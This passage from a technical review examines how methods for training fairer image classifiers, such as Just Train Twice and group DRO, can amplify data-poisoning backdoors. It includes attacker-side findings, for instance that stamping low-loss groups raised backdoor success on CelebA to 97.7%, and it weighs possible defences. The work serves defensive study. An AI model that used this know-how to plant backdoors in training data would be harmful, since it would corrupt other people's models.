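The impossibility result also applies only to methods that use a single loss cut-off. Under the theorem's conditions, poisons have a higher loss than minority examples, so any cut-off low enough to select the minority examples will select the poisons too. But a method could use two cut-offs, ignoring the examples with the highest losses and amplifying those just below. The theorem does not rule this out, and its conditions would make it easier.

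The theorem also does not fully apply to backdoors. It describes poisons that look exactly like clean examples, as in the subpopulation attack. A stamped image contains a trigger, so the theorem holds only while the first model ignores the trigger. It does not cover clean-label attacks at all.

One experiment supports the reasoning about which images an attacker should choose. On CelebA with Just Train Twice, the backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time when the attacker stamped men without blond hair, the group with the lowest average loss on a clean model. It succeeded 0.1% of the time with blond men, the group with the highest average loss. A blond man relabelled "not blond" has the label that the shortcut predicts. The first model probably classified such images correctly, so Just Train Twice would not have repeated them when training the second model.

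### Why triggers are easy to learn in some experiments and hard in others

In tests of the product of experts, the decoy branch and anti-backdoor learning, models learned triggers unusually fast. In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' experiments, the first model still misclassified 98.5% of the stamped landbirds after 60 passes through the data. These results don't contradict each other because the conditions were very different.

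Prevalence is the most obvious difference. The decoy study usually poisoned 10% of its images, or 5,000 in CIFAR-10, while the Waterbirds backdoor had about 48 poisoned images.

Regularisation, here a penalty on large parameters, probably matters as much. Just Train Twice used a penalty of 1.0 on Waterbirds, when the usual value for such networks is 0.0001. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with this penalty, ordinary training fitted only 35.7% of the waterbirds on land instead of all of them. Just Train Twice relies on this incomplete fit, since a first model that fits every training example has an empty error set. But the same penalty makes a rare trigger harder to learn, and weight decay also weakened rare links in the experiments with marked digits.

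The stage of training also matters. The CelebA backdoor used about 1,600 stamped images, many more than the Waterbirds backdoor, but the first model made only one pass through the data. In the decoy study, the difference between poisoned and clean images grew over the first six passes.

Finally, a weak trigger takes longer to learn than a strong one, and some poisons have no trigger. In the subpopulation attack, a model can only memorise the wrong labels. Gradient matching changes the images only faintly. The white square is easy to see but small, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues didn't test whether a larger one would have escaped selection.

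The CelebA experiment shows that how easily a model learns a trigger depends on the training run as well as the trigger. The first model misclassified 99.9% of the stamped images. Repeating the selected images 50 times raised the poisons' share of the training images from 1% to between 7% and 8% (again a calculated figure), and the same trigger then worked on the final model 97.7% of the time.

Amplifying neglected examples and suppressing easy cues can have opposite effects on the same rare trigger. Suppose the main model gives a landbird image stamped with the trigger a probability of 0.3 for its wrong label, "waterbird". In ordinary training, the update from this image is proportional to 0.7. Just Train Twice multiplies the image's influence by 100 if its first model hasn't learned the trigger. A product of experts reduces the factor of 0.7 to 0.02 if its weak model has learned the trigger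 and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99.

In both methods, however, the outcome depends on the first model. If the weak model in the product of experts hasn't learned the trigger and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.05, the update grows to 0.98, so the main model learns slightly more from the poison than in ordinary training. The table shows the outcomes expected from how each method works.

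| Method | First model hasn't learned the trigger | First model has learned the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | repeats the poisons many times | leaves the poisons alone, so their share falls |
| Product of experts | gives the poisons slightly more weight | gives the poisons almost no weight |
| Anti-backdoor learning | overlooks the poisons | sets some poisons aside and unlearns them |

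The shortcut examples that backdoored examples resemble change in the same way. Once a model has learned the trigger, the stamped landbirds resemble waterbirds on water, because an easy cue predicts their label. Before that, they resemble waterbirds on land, because they contradict the cue the model relies on. At that earlier stage, a method built to help the exceptions to a shortcut will also help the attacker, even though the trigger and the shortcut are both spurious features.

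### Possible ways out

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect defences that look for easy examples not to harm minority groups. But they argue that these defences would miss a realistic attack, because the attacker can inject only a few poisons, which a model won't learn quickly. That argument depends on the training settings as well as the number of poisons. In the experiments with marked digits, three images with a strong pattern were enough to create a measurable link.

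Known group labels would remove the need to guess which examples belong to a minority. For shortcuts, even approximate labels help. When Sagawa and colleagues gave group DRO a label for "wearing lipstick" instead of the person's sex, along with four irrelevant attributes, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty. With poisons, however, someone who recorded only the label and background of each Waterbirds image would put the 48 stamped landbirds in the same group as the 56 real waterbirds on land, and group DRO would then give extra weight to a group that was almost half poison. An annotator who also checked the species would catch the poisons, but would in effect be auditing the labels.

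Earlier work on fairness also suggests that knowing the groups isn't enough. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (2020) studied attacks on datasets that record race or sex. In the more effective attacks, most of the poisoned examples belonged to the smallest subgroup.

A small set of trusted clean examples might help more. Some defences learn what clean data look like from 10 to 1,000 of these examples, then reject training examples that differ. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues point out that a random clean set contains few minority examples. A set of 1,000 with the same proportions as Waterbirds would include about 12 waterbirds on land, and a set of 100 would include about one. The defence could then mistake other waterbirds on land for poisons. A clean set with equal numbers from every group might avoid this, but such a set is hard to collect and hard to guarantee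 free of poison.

A developer who uses Just Train Twice already needs a validation set with group labels, which could serve as this clean set if someone checked it carefully. Such a set is harder to get in practice than it was for Waterbirds, where Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures themselves and so could divide each type of bird equally between backgrounds in the validation set. Most developers would have to split off part of their skewed training data.

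Another approach is to make the reweighting less sensitive to outliers. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found in *DORO* that methods which concentrate on the highest-loss examples are unstable on large real datasets, partly because those examples include outliers. DORO filters out the examples with the most extreme losses, then gives extra weight to the remaining difficult ones. This use of two cut-offs, which the impossibility theorem does not rule out, improved accuracy and stability in their experiments on outliers in general.

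DORO may not be reliable enough to stop an attacker. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), which also aims to handle contaminated data and shifts between groups together, criticises DORO's training algorithm because it is not guaranteed to converge. The paper also shows that the filtering can fail even when only estimating an average. Yang and colleagues, who developed EPIc, give a more practical reason for doubt. When they dropped the training examples with the highest loss, they lost more clean images than with EPIc and still missed many of the effective gradient-matching poisons, because those poisons did not have the highest losses.
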